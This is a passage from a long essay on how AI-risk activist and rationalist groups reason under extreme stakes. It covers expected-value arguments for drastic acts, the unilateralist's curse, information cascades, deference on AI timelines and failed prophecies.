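The beliefs that did the harm were mostly about other people in and around the group, such as what their real motives were, what they carried in their minds, or what one could justifiably do to them. Dill persuaded some followers that he was a genius who would achieve great things once he stopped being depressed, and that almost any sacrifice for him was therefore worthwhile. Many arguments about existential risk have the same form, in which an enormous future benefit outweighs any present sacrifice, but accepting everything PauseAI says about AI would not oblige anyone to make sacrifices for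 Dill. Blume believed the stakes were enormous, and that gave him a reason to get out of bed.

Taylor's case is harder to explain this way. After working for more than a year with colleagues who took seriously the idea that a blog post about AI could help destroy the world, she came to believe that she could destroy it with her thoughts. The drugs and lost sleep surely contributed, but the content of her delusion was an extension of the warnings she had heard at work.

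### Whether such groups are more common here

One of Brennan's interviewees suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, but that their dysfunction is more interesting. Abusive workplaces, rape and even murder occur everywhere, and a murder with a philosophical justification gets more attention than one without. Taylor thinks that ordinary corporations often damage their employees' mental health, and that San Francisco start-ups regularly produce structures like Leverage's. Brennan points out that the long sessions of psychological self-examination aren't unique to rationalists and have been common in the Bay Area for decades.

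The objection is a good one, and nobody has the figures to answer it. Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs, some of which seem to have done no harm. A commenter on Curzi's essay guessed in 2021 that there were about fifty small rationalist and effective altruist groups. Dividing one number by the other would be a mistake, because Brennan and the commenter were counting different things over different periods. A fair comparison would need a list of all such groups, including the uneventful ones, and a similar list for start-ups, churches or political organisations in the same city. Until someone draws up those lists, people can only guess whether rationalists are unusually prone to forming groups like the ones Brennan counts or whether their groups just get more press coverage.

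## What urgency and extreme stakes do to judgement

People who believe that everyone may die soon see an enormous amount to gain by acting and little time to check whether the action will work. This can distort their decisions even in a group where nobody controls or threatens anyone.

### How a tiny probability can justify almost anything

Suppose an activist is considering a drastic act that has a 1 in 10 million chance of preventing human extinction. The standard way to value a gamble is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add up the results, which gives the expected value. With 8 billion people alive, that is

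8,000,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 800 expected lives.

Few people would blame someone for giving up a career or a few years of freedom to save 800 strangers. If an activist correctly estimates that an action would save as many lives, it justifies the same sacrifices, and perhaps pressing other people to make them too. One of Brennan's interviewees worried that this kind of reasoning, "something, something dead babies", can justify an awful lot.

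But the act might also do harm, for example by turning the public against a campaign that was about to win a treaty. Suppose there is a 2 in 10 million chance that the act causes an extinction that would not otherwise have happened. That subtracts 1,600 lives from the sum, making the total minus 800.

The expected value of a blockade is 8 billion lives times the difference between the probability that it saves the world and the probability that it causes the world to be lost, so its sign depends only on which probability is larger. Nobody can measure either one. Learning from experience how often a 1 in 10 million event happens would take records of tens of millions of similar cases, and there are no records of worlds saved or lost because of a blockade. An activist who counts the chance of the good outcome but puts the chance of the bad one at zero has probably not thought about the bad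 one for very long.

Acting on a small probability can be reasonable when there is good evidence that the action helps. The chance that a ten-mile drive in the United States ends in a death is around 1 in 10 million, but wearing a seat belt still makes sense because decades of crash records show that belts save far more people than they harm.

Enormous stakes can also appear on both sides of the debate over pausing AI. In the LessWrong post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk, and that a pause now would probably end the investment boom that makes superintelligence possible. The post's slogan is "if no one builds it, everyone dies". A PauseAI volunteer would reject this argument, but both sides can claim that billions of lives are at stake, so the size of the stakes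 won't settle the disagreement.

Most campaigners would say they don't rely on tiny probabilities. Many have a high p(doom), the probability a person gives to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. People inside AI companies can have a high p(doom) too. Anthropic's alignment lead put the chance of extinction this decade at over 10%, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). But p(doom) measures only the danger, and judging whether a particular act is justified also requires the chance that the act would reduce that danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose own estimate of the danger is very high, makes this point in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026). He asks how certain you would have to be that your child had terminal cancer before you started killing puppies, and answers that your certainty doesn't matter because killing puppies doesn't cure cancer.

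Writing to a member of parliament is still worth doing on a rough guess that it might help, because a letter takes an hour and is unlikely to do much damage. This kind of calculation is dangerous when the harm or sacrifice is large and certain, and only a benefit that can't be measured could outweigh it.

### One member in fifty

Someone in a group may carry out such an act even if nearly everyone else judges it correctly. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a situation in which several people could each take some step alone. They all want what is best for everyone, but each has to estimate whether the step would do good, and their estimates contain random errors. If the step is in fact harmful, it will still happen if just one person's estimate is optimistic enough. The most optimistic person therefore effectively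 decides for the group, and the larger the group, the further that person's estimate is likely to be from the truth.

If each of N people independently has a probability p of wrongly concluding that a drastic act is justified, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is 2%, that chance is about 18% in a group of 10, 64% in a group of 50, and 98% in a group of 200.

These figures are not a forecast for any real group. Many people who judge an act justified never carry it out. If only one in ten did, the figure for 50 members would fall from 64% to just under 10%. Members also read the same posts and talk to each other, so their errors are not independent. This makes it less likely that someone errs alone and more likely that many err together.

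One of the paper's historical cases shows how an emergency can change a careful person's mind. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that a chain reaction in uranium could produce an explosion of unprecedented power, and vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether he was wrong to speak.

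They propose that people in this position should become less willing to act alone, and that how much less should depend on how many others could take the same step. One way to do this is to ask, "If I am the only one who thinks this is a good idea, what does that tell me?" In one version of their model, the only person able to act should go ahead whenever the estimated benefit is above zero. If four people could act, each should hold back unless the estimated benefit is at least as large as a typical error in the estimate.

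*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a LessWrong post, argues that the unilateralist's curse doesn't afflict everyone who acts alone, because people who allow for their own fallibility largely escape it. That is correct, and the paper's own model shows it too. But this adjustment takes some thought and a rough idea of how many others have considered the same act and decided against it, so someone who believes there are only days left is unlikely to make it.

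*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends acting alone, and notes that people tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop someone else from acting. A group's leaders could easily use it to silence a whistleblower. Bostrom and colleagues' model gives them some support, since publishing a secret is one of its main examples and can't be undone. But the model gives no reason to stop members from disagreeing openly. The first remedy Bostrom and colleagues suggest is sharing evidence and reasoning, and a group that punishes dissent loses that remedy.

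### People in a hurry

John Darley and Daniel Batson published the best-known experiment on haste and moral behaviour in 1973 as *From Jerusalem to Jericho*. They asked students at Princeton Theological Seminary to walk to another building and give a short talk. Some were to talk about the parable of the Good Samaritan, who stops to help an injured stranger after two religious men have passed him by, and others about jobs for seminary graduates. The experimenters told some students that they were already late, some that they were just on time, and some that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed an accomplice of the experimenters, who was slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning.

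Of the students with time to spare, 63% offered some help, compared with 45% of those on time and 10% of those running late. Some students stepped over the man on their way to give a talk about the Good Samaritan.

There were only forty students, so these percentages stand for about five out of eight, ten out of twenty-two and one out of ten. If two or three more students in the late group had helped, the result would have been much less striking. Anthony Greenwald pointed out in 1975 that the sample was also too small to rule out an effect of thinking about the parable, although the experiment became famous as evidence that there was none. Of the students due to talk about the parable, 53% helped, compared with 29% of the others.

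In 1978, Batson and other colleagues ran a follow-up at the University of Kansas that is closer to an activist's situation. They varied whether students were in a hurry and whether the students thought the experimenter badly needed their data. Haste reduced helping mainly among those who believed their errand was important. This suggests that the hurried students failed to help because they felt someone else was relying on them, not because they were callous. A campaigner absorbed in urgent work may fail to notice a colleague in distress for the same reason.

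There seems to be no large, preregistered repeat of the seminary experiment, and newer research on time pressure gives reason for caution. In 2012 David Rand and two colleagues reported that people gave more to a common pot when they had to decide within ten seconds. Twenty-one laboratories repeated the key study, and Bouwmeester and colleagues published the combined results in 2017. Across all participants, the difference in contributions was close to zero (−0.37 percentage points). About two-thirds of the people under time pressure had missed the deadline, and when the analysts excluded everyone who had broken the time limits, an effect of about ten points reappeared. That effect probably arose because people who answer quickly differ from those who don't.

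In a 2016 study, Tinghög and colleagues tested whether haste makes people more willing to harm one person for the sake of several. They gave dilemmas of this kind to more than 1,400 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. Some participants answered under time pressure or while doing another task, but neither condition changed the answers.

There is some evidence that hurry affects whom people stop to help, but little that it changes what they think is right. All of these experiments lasted minutes, while an activist can feel short of time for years. Nobody seems to have tested how such prolonged time pressure affects judgement.

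### "Drop everything"

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of racing to superintelligence. His thread had 169 million views within days, according to paddo. Lambert wrote in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026) that some of the most extreme views of the risk had reached the masses, partly because "fear sells".

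About a week after the resignation, PauseAI's chief executive, Fournes, published *Crunch Time is Now. Drop Everything*, asking readers to spend the next few days doing nothing but contacting journalists and policymakers, going to protests and speaking out in public. "We need to act over a matter of days, not weeks or months," Fournes wrote, urging people to call in favours and work overtime. Fournes described feeling "hopeful, stressed, terrified, ecstatic".

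The appeal is serious and, in several respects, reasonable. Everything it asks for is lawful, the period is short, and public attention does fade. Someone who cancelled a week of meetings to brief politicians would have lost very little if the opportunity turned out to be smaller than it looked. The risk is that such appeals follow one another. In rationalist circles, "crunch time" had once meant the whole century. When the next alarm came in November, Häggström's *Crunch time is now more than ever* (2026) called for pulling the emergency brakes "pretty much immediately". Each new appeal may have good reasons behind it, but an all-out effort that is harmless for four days could do real damage over four months.

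In another comment, Fournes argued that getting people to "freak out as fast as possible" was the best chance of lowering the odds of extinction. Matthew Hall of Stop AI would presumably disagree, since he thinks that very frightened people shut down. Fournes was more careful when he wrote about PauseAI's finances, saying that he tries not to make people more worried than the situation warrants because that would demotivate them.

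Urgency can also make precision look like weakness. At a November protest outside Anthropic, a speaker shouted "shut it down!" to cheers, then took the microphone back to explain that this referred only to recursive self-improvement, AI that builds more capable AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *The pro-Anthropic protest*, thought the clarification spoiled a powerful moment and that the protesters' half-hearted message failed to convey urgency. This may be right as advice on public speaking, but the speaker was correcting a misstatement of what the protesters wanted, and a movement that discourages such corrections will find it harder to notice its mistakes.

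### Studying, working, saving and having children

Many of the choices that urgency affects are private and depend on a person's timelines, meaning their estimates of when very powerful AI will arrive. Some years ago, one reply to the Effective Altruism Forum question *Is it crunch time yet?* recommended a normal plan, such as getting into the best possible PhD programme. The writer preferred much better help in five or ten years to "not-very-good help now". In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, published in November 2026, Jurkovic gave nearly the opposite advice. He thought superintelligence might well arrive by early 2028, and told people in non-technical AI safety jobs to switch to work that could bring about a pause or a sharp slowdown within six to twelve months.

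Both pieces of advice make sense given their timelines, so an error in the timelines can do a lot of harm. The volunteer who put her astrophysics degree on hold thought humanity had about two years left. In 2025 Forbes described other students who had left Harvard and MIT over AI. One of them, Alice Blair, said, "I was concerned I might not be alive to graduate because of AGI." She found work as a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. People who leave university and find no such job are worse off, and reporters are less likely to hear about them.

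Brennan describes people who believe humanity is about to go extinct and so struggle to see the point of becoming a nurse or a novelist. Many of them lack the skills for AI research or policy, so they attach themselves to any project that seems as if it might help. They may collect rejections or drift between small grants and badly run non-profits, and the least lucky end up in a dysfunctional group. Belief in short timelines can therefore make a group harder to leave, without anyone intending it, because members no longer value the life outside.

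People can give up money out of conviction more than haste. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, summarises press accounts that Coxon resigned two months before his equity vested. Goertzel, a critic, argues that Coxon had feared AI long before he took the job. If so, the resignation is weak evidence that a sudden sense of emergency changes people's choices.

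Some people have stopped saving for retirement. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told The Atlantic in 2025 that he puts nothing aside for it. "I just don't expect the world to be around," he said. Saving nothing makes sense for someone who is nearly certain of doom. But for someone who puts the chance of catastrophe before retirement at 50%, a pension is still worth about half as much as it would be otherwise, because they may well live to need the money. The same goes for a degree. A high p(doom) is a reason to save or study somewhat less, but only near-certainty justifies stopping altogether.

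Decisions about children are harder to document, because few people announce that they have decided against having any. Julia Wise, a longtime organiser in effective altruism, wrote in 2024 about raising her three children "on the eve of AI", so people who expect upheaval don't all make the same choice. Postponing children is riskier than postponing a degree, because a student can usually go back to university at 30, while a woman who waits from 36 to 42 to see what happens with AI may lose the chance for good.

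People may also want to believe in long timelines because they are comforting, even though an organiser may prefer that they believe in short ones. A commenter on *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a 2025 LessWrong post, gave a 50% chance of very powerful AI by the end of 2028, and added that it had been "really nice, psychologically" to see his timelines lengthen again. The post proposes checking in 2028 whether things have gone more slowly than worried people expected. This would at least give people a chance to stop being alarmed, provided that they write down beforehand what "more slowly" means.

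### When urgency is correct

An obvious objection is that people should hurry in a real emergency. Fournes has described calling the emergency services from a room with a carbon monoxide leak, while his thoughts came at about one word per second. Telling him to sleep on it would have been terrible advice. By the same reasoning, if AI is as dangerous as the activists think, staying calm is a mistake, and worrying about their state of mind distracts from the danger.

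The events of autumn 2026 strengthen this reply. In early November METR, an independent evaluator, published a report on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and many observers shortened their timelines. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a former head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, thought an AI takeover was possible within six to twelve months and called for a pause. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) notes that Christiano also stressed that the timing was highly uncertain. But even a modest chance of that outcome would justify great haste, and an activist who put off campaigning until after finals could have made the greater error.

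Urgency can be a correct reading of the evidence, and dropping everything for it is not irrational. But people can know that time is short without knowing which action will help. When Fournes could not understand the operator's question about whether the room smelled of anything, he repeated it to the people around him and then handed over the phone. Gas rather than hurry had impaired his judgement, but the remedy of turning to other people would be much the same in both cases.

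Yudkowsky offered a more general answer in his 2008 essay *Ethical Injunctions*. An ethical injunction is a rule against doing certain things even when they seem right. He writes that you should never murder an innocent person who has helped you, because you are far more likely to be mistaken than right about the murder. His first reason for such rules is that people run on "corrupted hardware". The glossary entry *Ethical Injunction* explains that evolution may have given humans both an honest wish to do good and a tendency to enjoy abusing power, so that they sincerely expect not to be corrupted. His second reason is that some acts, such as deceiving the public for a good cause, are gambles that occasionally fail disastrously for reasons the person never considered.

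Yudkowsky doubts that people can safely include these risks in the calculation and break the rule if the answer is still positive, because whatever corrupted the first calculation can corrupt the second. He also observes that people who think they have outgrown their ethics always seem to want looser rules. If a large enough expected value can outweigh a scruple, the prospect of preventing extinction will always outweigh it, so the scruple gives no protection when someone is most likely to need it. A firm rule against harming people therefore matters most when the stakes seem highest, and members should adopt it before they are tempted.

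Such a rule will sometimes be wrong. Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether he can endorse injunctions that hold in every possible situation, and he describes a case that troubles him. In 1944 Knut Haukelid and other saboteurs sank a Norwegian ferry carrying heavy water for the German atomic programme, and eighteen people died. A watchman had found the saboteurs on board and let them stay because he believed they were hiding from the Gestapo. Haukelid thought of warning him but decided it might endanger the mission. Yudkowsky thinks the Germans very likely would not have got the bomb anyway, yet he writes that he can't criticise the decision.

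But Haukelid did not make that decision alone. The saboteurs had radioed London to ask whether destroying the heavy water was worth the reprisals it might bring, and London told them to go ahead.

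## How agreement inside a group is mistaken for evidence

Consulting other people protects someone from their own mistakes only if those people know something they don't. Few members of an activist group can check the technical arguments about AI themselves, so they sensibly look at what better-informed people believe. But those people may have done the same. A newcomer who joins a group where everyone expects catastrophe may take the agreement as strong evidence, even when most members are repeating one writer.

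### How a cascade starts

In an information cascade, one person after another follows earlier opinions instead of their own evidence. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) showed in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* that a cascade can start among people who reason well and feel no pressure to conform.

In their simplest model, people in a queue decide one after another whether to do something, such as join a campaign. At the start, joining is equally likely to be worthwhile or not. Each person gets a private hint that is right with probability p, which is the same for everyone and above one half. They can see what the people ahead of them did, but not the hints those people had.

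Anna goes first. She has only her own hint, which is favourable, so she joins. Ben can infer that her hint was favourable. If his is favourable too, he joins, and if it is unfavourable, the two hints cancel out and he tosses a coin. Suppose he joins. Chloe now knows that Anna had a favourable hint and that Ben probably did. Together these outweigh a single unfavourable hint, so she joins whatever her own hint is. David therefore can't infer her hint from her choice. He is in the same position as Chloe, so he joins too, as does everyone after him, and a hundred people may end up marching because of Anna's hint and Ben's coin toss.

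If Anna and Ben choose differently, Chloe has to rely on her own hint and the process starts again. But even when the hints are barely better than guesses, the chance that a cascade begins within the first ten people is above 99.9%.

If the hints are right 70% of the time, the model gives about a 75% chance that the queue settles on the right choice and a 25% chance that it settles on the wrong one. Someone who arrives late therefore does slightly better by following the crowd than by trusting a private hint. Following is sensible for each person, but it leaves nearly all of the group's information unused. If a hundred people had pooled their hints and gone with the majority, they would almost never have been wrong.

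A well-informed leader can make a group waste more of its information. If Anna's hint is even slightly more reliable than everyone else's, Ben ignores his own and the cascade starts with him. The people behind him would be better off if Anna's hint were slightly less reliable than theirs, because Ben's choice would then reflect his own hint.

Real campaigners also talk to each other, which helps if they share their evidence and not just their conclusions. A student who hears why a friend left university, for example, learns more than one who only sees the friend leave. In a version of the model where people can see all the earlier hints, a long enough run of contrary hints changes everybody's behaviour.

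Cascades are also fragile, because they rest on the evidence of only a few early people. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated what happens when hints are right 75% of the time and new public information occasionally appears. Without new public information, the thousandth person has an 81% chance of being in the correct cascade. With an average of ten public signals along the way, the chance rises to 98%. New models and test results provide such signals about timelines every few months. There are far fewer signals about p(doom), since nobody could check their estimate after an extinction, so a mistaken consensus about it could probably last much longer.

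### Counting one opinion five times

Suppose a newcomer thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, and then hears five members say that it will. Suppose also that one informed opinion should double the odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. A belief of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. If the five members reached their views independently, the odds double five times:

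1/9 × 2⁵ = 32/9

Odds of 32 to 9 are a probability of 32/41, or about 78%. If all five members took the view from one author, the newcomer has heard only one independent opinion. The odds then double once, to 2 to 9, a probability of 2/11, or about 18%. If two members worked it out separately and the other three copied, the probability is about 31%. The conversation could sound the same in all these cases, so the newcomer would have to ask each member where the view came from.

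People often fail to make this correction even when they have the information to do it. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) asked people to estimate an unknown number from several computers' reports. For some participants, one computer's estimate also went into the other reports. The paper's appendix scores the results on a scale where 0 means allowing fully for this repetition and 1 means ignoring it. The median was 0.68 among 47 people, and raising the stakes barely changed it (0.65). In a simpler version of the task, the median was 0.00. People can evidently correct for repetition when it is easy to see, but it seldom is in a social movement.

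Agreement can be uninformative even if nobody copied anyone else's opinion. Nguyen, in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, imagines someone who believes in the Paleo diet and chooses trusted advisers because they believe in it too, so their agreement was certain from the start. People likewise join PauseAI because AI worries them. If only people who already agreed would be at a meeting, hearing them agree should leave the newcomer's estimate at 10%. It would be more informative to know what share of people who examined the arguments with an open mind were convinced, but those who weren't convinced don't come to meetings.

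### Whose timelines people adopt

Members of the AI safety and effective altruism communities have discussed this problem for years. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke (2022) suspected that people were treating one another's forecasts as independent evidence when everything they knew came from perhaps ten people. Clarke thought discussions of p(doom) might have the same problem, and suggested that anyone who states a number also say where it came from.

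Ninety-one forum users answered a survey that Clarke advertised with the post. They most often said they relied on their own judgement or on Ajeya Cotra, who had written a long report on timelines at Open Philanthropy. Each of these answers was at least twice as common as any other. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky were the next most common answers. Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky held closely related views, so they did not represent three separate opinions.

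The survey gives some support to Clarke's suspicion, though respondents named a wider range of people than Clarke had expected. The respondents were volunteers, and some may have claimed to think for themselves because it sounds better. Nobody seems to have asked members of PauseAI or Stop AI the same questions.

People can have trouble telling whether they are deferring. A commenter under Clarke's post warned that someone who hears "AI is N years away" along with some technical reasons may think the reasons convinced them when they were really trusting the speaker. The speaker may also have left out the counterarguments. Experts are also a selected group, since few people become string theorists without finding string theory promising. The same selection probably applies to AI safety researchers, who tend to enter the field because they are worried, and to AI company employees, who tend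 to think AI is worth building.

Professional forecasters face these problems as well. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research group led by former OpenAI employee Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and superintelligence soon follows. In the group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Kokotajlo's co-author Eli Lifland reviews his own earlier forecasts. In 2021 he allowed for the possibility that people in AI safety are biased towards short timelines. In mid-2024 he moved his median date for AI as good as top human experts at nearly everything from 2038 to 2035. He has partly forgotten why, but thinks it was at least partly because he had spent a lot of time around people with shorter timelines. They may have had good arguments, but he can no longer say what they were.

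Agreement between methods, like agreement between people, can be mistaken for evidence. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) used three methods to extrapolate when AI will be able to replace a company's programmers. Kokotajlo was struck that all three gave him nearly the same date "independently", and became somewhat more confident. But he had guessed the main inputs to all three himself, and they fed into the same larger model. The researchers acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs. Kokotajlo also partly deferred to Lifland and another researcher on one important input, so his forecast and Lifland's are not fully independent.

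### Views people never hear and views they distrust

New information can end a cascade only if people hear it and take it seriously. Nguyen calls a group an epistemic bubble if its members don't hear other views, often because none of their friends hold them. In an echo chamber, members hear other views but have learned to distrust anyone who holds them. One good conversation with an outsider may change the mind of someone in a bubble, but it can strengthen the beliefs of people in an echo chamber, because they expected the outsider to disagree and already have an explanation for it.

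Activists often explain a critic's disagreement by saying "they are paid by the labs", which can be a fair point. A researcher whose shares will be worth millions if the company keeps growing has a motive to believe that its models are safe, and may not notice that motive. It is reasonable to ask that researcher for data, or to look for someone without shares who has reached the same conclusion. By the same reasoning, employees are more credible when they speak against their interest, as when 1,200 of them petitioned for the means to slow down.

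The remark becomes a way of dismissing all criticism when nothing a critic could say would get a hearing. A group may, for example, believe company employees only when those employees are frightened. It may also extend the charge to people who used to take company money or who live with someone who does. The AI safety world is so small that this would disqualify almost everyone. Activists have incentives too, since PauseAI depends on donors who give because they are alarmed. People who defend AI companies can avoid an argument just as easily by calling every critic a doomer.

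Distrust can even push people towards the opposite view. Geoffrey Miller, commenting under Clarke's post, called this "anti-deference". If Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic, says that current methods can't produce human-level AI, people who don't take him seriously may become more confident that it is close. That would make sense only if Marcus were wrong more often than chance. If his opinion is merely uninformative, it shouldn't change theirs.

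There is no good evidence on whether any of the groups campaigning against advanced AI is an echo chamber in this sense. PauseAI's leaders and staff have argued with critics in public, under da Rui and Fournes's appeal, which is some evidence that PauseAI is not one. But the people who join such arguments may not be typical members. A Stop AI protester, by contrast, called a conference speaker a murderer, which did little to invite a reply.

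### *When Prophecy Fails*

When a predicted event doesn't happen on the date given, believers get unusually clear evidence that they were wrong. For decades, the standard account of how they respond came from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They and several paid observers had joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife who believed that aliens were sending her messages. She expected a great flood on 21 December 1954 and believed a flying saucer would rescue her followers before it came.

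Neither arrived. According to the book, Martin then received a message that her group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. Followers who had done little recruiting before began eagerly spreading the word. The psychologists concluded that people who have sacrificed a great deal for a belief and have the support of fellow believers may respond to its failure by believing more strongly and seeking converts. The book helped launch Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, which concerns the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs.

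Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, used Festinger's newly unsealed papers to argue that the book's central claims are false and that its authors knew this. Martin had reported alien instructions to spread the news as early as April 1954. In August her follower Charles Laughead, a physician, wrote to more than fifty editors and publishers. According to the book, apparently none printed his letter, but Kelly found it in the September issue of a magazine. By Kelly's account, Martin recanted after the prophecy failed, and the group soon dissolved.

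The papers also suggest that the researchers caused some of the behavior they recorded. Members revered Riecken and called him Brother Henry. On the night the prophecy failed, he mocked Martin's first attempt to explain it and walked out, and Laughead followed him. When Riecken asked for help with his doubts, Laughead said that he had given up just about everything and added, "I can't afford to doubt." Riecken then went back inside and announced that his own doubts were gone. Martin brightened and began to write the message about the light.

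Kelly's evidence about the researchers' conduct is stronger than some of his evidence about timing. Several of his examples of early recruiting date from 18 and 19 December, after a first saucer had failed to come, when the book's theory predicts that recruiting should increase. Kelly replies that the researchers shifted the moment of failure to suit their data. The messages from April and the letter from August are much harder to reconcile with the book. The blog post *Did Leon Festinger commit some sort of research fraud?* (2025) quotes The Debrief's assessment that the ethical breaches are clear but that not everyone thinks Kelly has completely overturned the older work.

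Later studies mostly did not find the same pattern in other groups. Kelly cites a Baha'i group that lost members, conviction and enthusiasm after its prediction for a specific date failed, and research that found Jehovah's Witnesses recruited less successfully after failed prophecies. He also argues that scholars overestimate how many groups survive such failures, because groups that collapse are harder to find and study. One influential review listed five groups that survived, but Kelly argues that two of them fell apart immediately, one lost many members, and nobody can verify what happened to another.

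Scholars had even counted Martin's group as a survivor. The rationalist community relied on the story too. The LessWrong post *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* notes that Yudkowsky drew on it for his essay on evaporative cooling, in which a group becomes more extreme on average because its moderates leave. Many citations over seventy years had made one disputed account look like a well-established finding.

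If Kelly is right, a failed forecast is more likely to shrink an activist group than to make it fanatical. It could still be very hard on individual members. Laughead had lost his job at a university health centre over his beliefs, so he had a lot to lose by admitting a mistake, whether or not Riecken prompted him to talk about it.

### How forecasters revised their dates

AI forecasters have changed their minds in public many times. The table gives the dates by which Kokotajlo and Lifland thought AI had a 50% chance of being as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The figures come from the AI Futures Project's history, which partly reconstructs the older ones, and from its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

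| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

During 2025 they moved their dates later, partly because they had corrected their model and partly because progress was slower than in the scenario. In early 2026 they moved both dates about a year and a half earlier, after coding agents improved faster than they had expected. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead moved their dates slightly earlier again. They estimated that events were going 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027* and listed the scenario's errors. For example, China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, and a survey showed less growth in public attention to AI than they had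 predicted.

The forecasters' revisions were very different from Martin's message about the light. The forecasters wrote down their numbers, changed them before the deadline and explained why. They also moved their dates both earlier and later, whereas a group protecting a belief would probably only postpone them.

But forecasts like these can hardly ever fail outright. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) notes that Kokotajlo's 80% range ran from 2027 to some time after 2050, leaving a one in five chance of dates outside it. Ord thinks everyone should be about this uncertain, because well-informed experts disagree so much. He is probably right, but no single uneventful year can then show such a forecast to be wrong, so a critic has to check the smaller predictions along the way.

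The public mostly heard "2027" without the range. Kokotajlo's own median was already 2028 when the scenario came out. A co-author explained in a comment on Ord's essay that 2027 had been the median when they began writing, and that changing a nearly finished draft would have been a lot of work. Ord expects some people to treat the whole concern as discredited if 2027 passes uneventfully. Activists who planned their lives around that year would have a harder time than forecasters, who can quickly revise a median, because a degree or job is harder to get back after giving it up.

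### When the minority was right

Early concern about AI went against prevailing opinion, and people who deferred to it did badly. Ord recalls that before ChatGPT, people with long timelines saw no sign that human-level AI would arrive in the next thirty years. Many who still count as having long timelines now expect it in ten or twenty. Over five years, the average forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus fell from about fifty years away to about five.

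Kokotajlo published a year-by-year forecast in 2021. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander says that by 2025 it read like a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years in between. Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, but anyone can check the old forecast against events. Brennan adds that rationalists were right about COVID-19 while many others said masks didn't work. Being right about the speed of AI progress is good evidence of skill in forecasting it, but much weaker evidence about whether AI will cause human extinction.

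People who reject the usual experts can still depend on other people's judgment. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, told Brennan that rationalists "do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities." Brennan thinks deference among effective altruists usually leads to nothing worse than badly thought-out opinions about charities. Deference becomes dangerous when someone takes drastic action based on a conclusion that neither they nor any outside institution has checked.

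Outsiders make shared mistakes too. When the forecasters published new dates around the start of 2026, the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror compared them with the single most likely year from the old forecast, according to the AI Futures Project, which made the change look bigger than it was. The newspapers may have followed one another or made the mistake separately. The forecasters admit that they had not displayed the right figures prominently.

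AI companies have the same weakness, since their employees share colleagues, tools and financial interests. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that AI made them about four times as productive at coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead think the staff probably overestimated, and Kokotajlo's own estimate was about two times. Anthropic has also forecast extremely powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* predicted that this forecast would be clearly wrong by mid-2027. Redwood works on AI safety, so not everyone who worries about AI accepts the most alarming forecast.

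Nobody can check everything, so deferring to experts is often the best available choice. Nguyen gives the example of scientists who agree about climate change. Most have not analysed the data themselves but trust the specialists who have. Their agreement is still some evidence, because they have good grounds for choosing whom to trust. It is less obvious whom to trust about AI. *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told* reports that the median expert in surveys of AI researchers gave only a 20% chance of full automation by 2048. Full automation is a more demanding milestone than the one in the table, but someone who deferred to those researchers would still plan a very different life from someone who deferred to Kokotajlo.

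Following a single source can also work out well. Evan Gaensbauer, commenting on Clarke's post, recalled that in 2018 more than a dozen people told him AI was about to reach a certain threshold. When he asked why, they said smart people they trusted were saying so. He asked some of those people, who had heard it from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Almost nobody could explain the reasoning, but Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later. They were all repeating one person's opinion, but that person was in an unusually good position to know.

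## How competition for standing pushes groups to extremes

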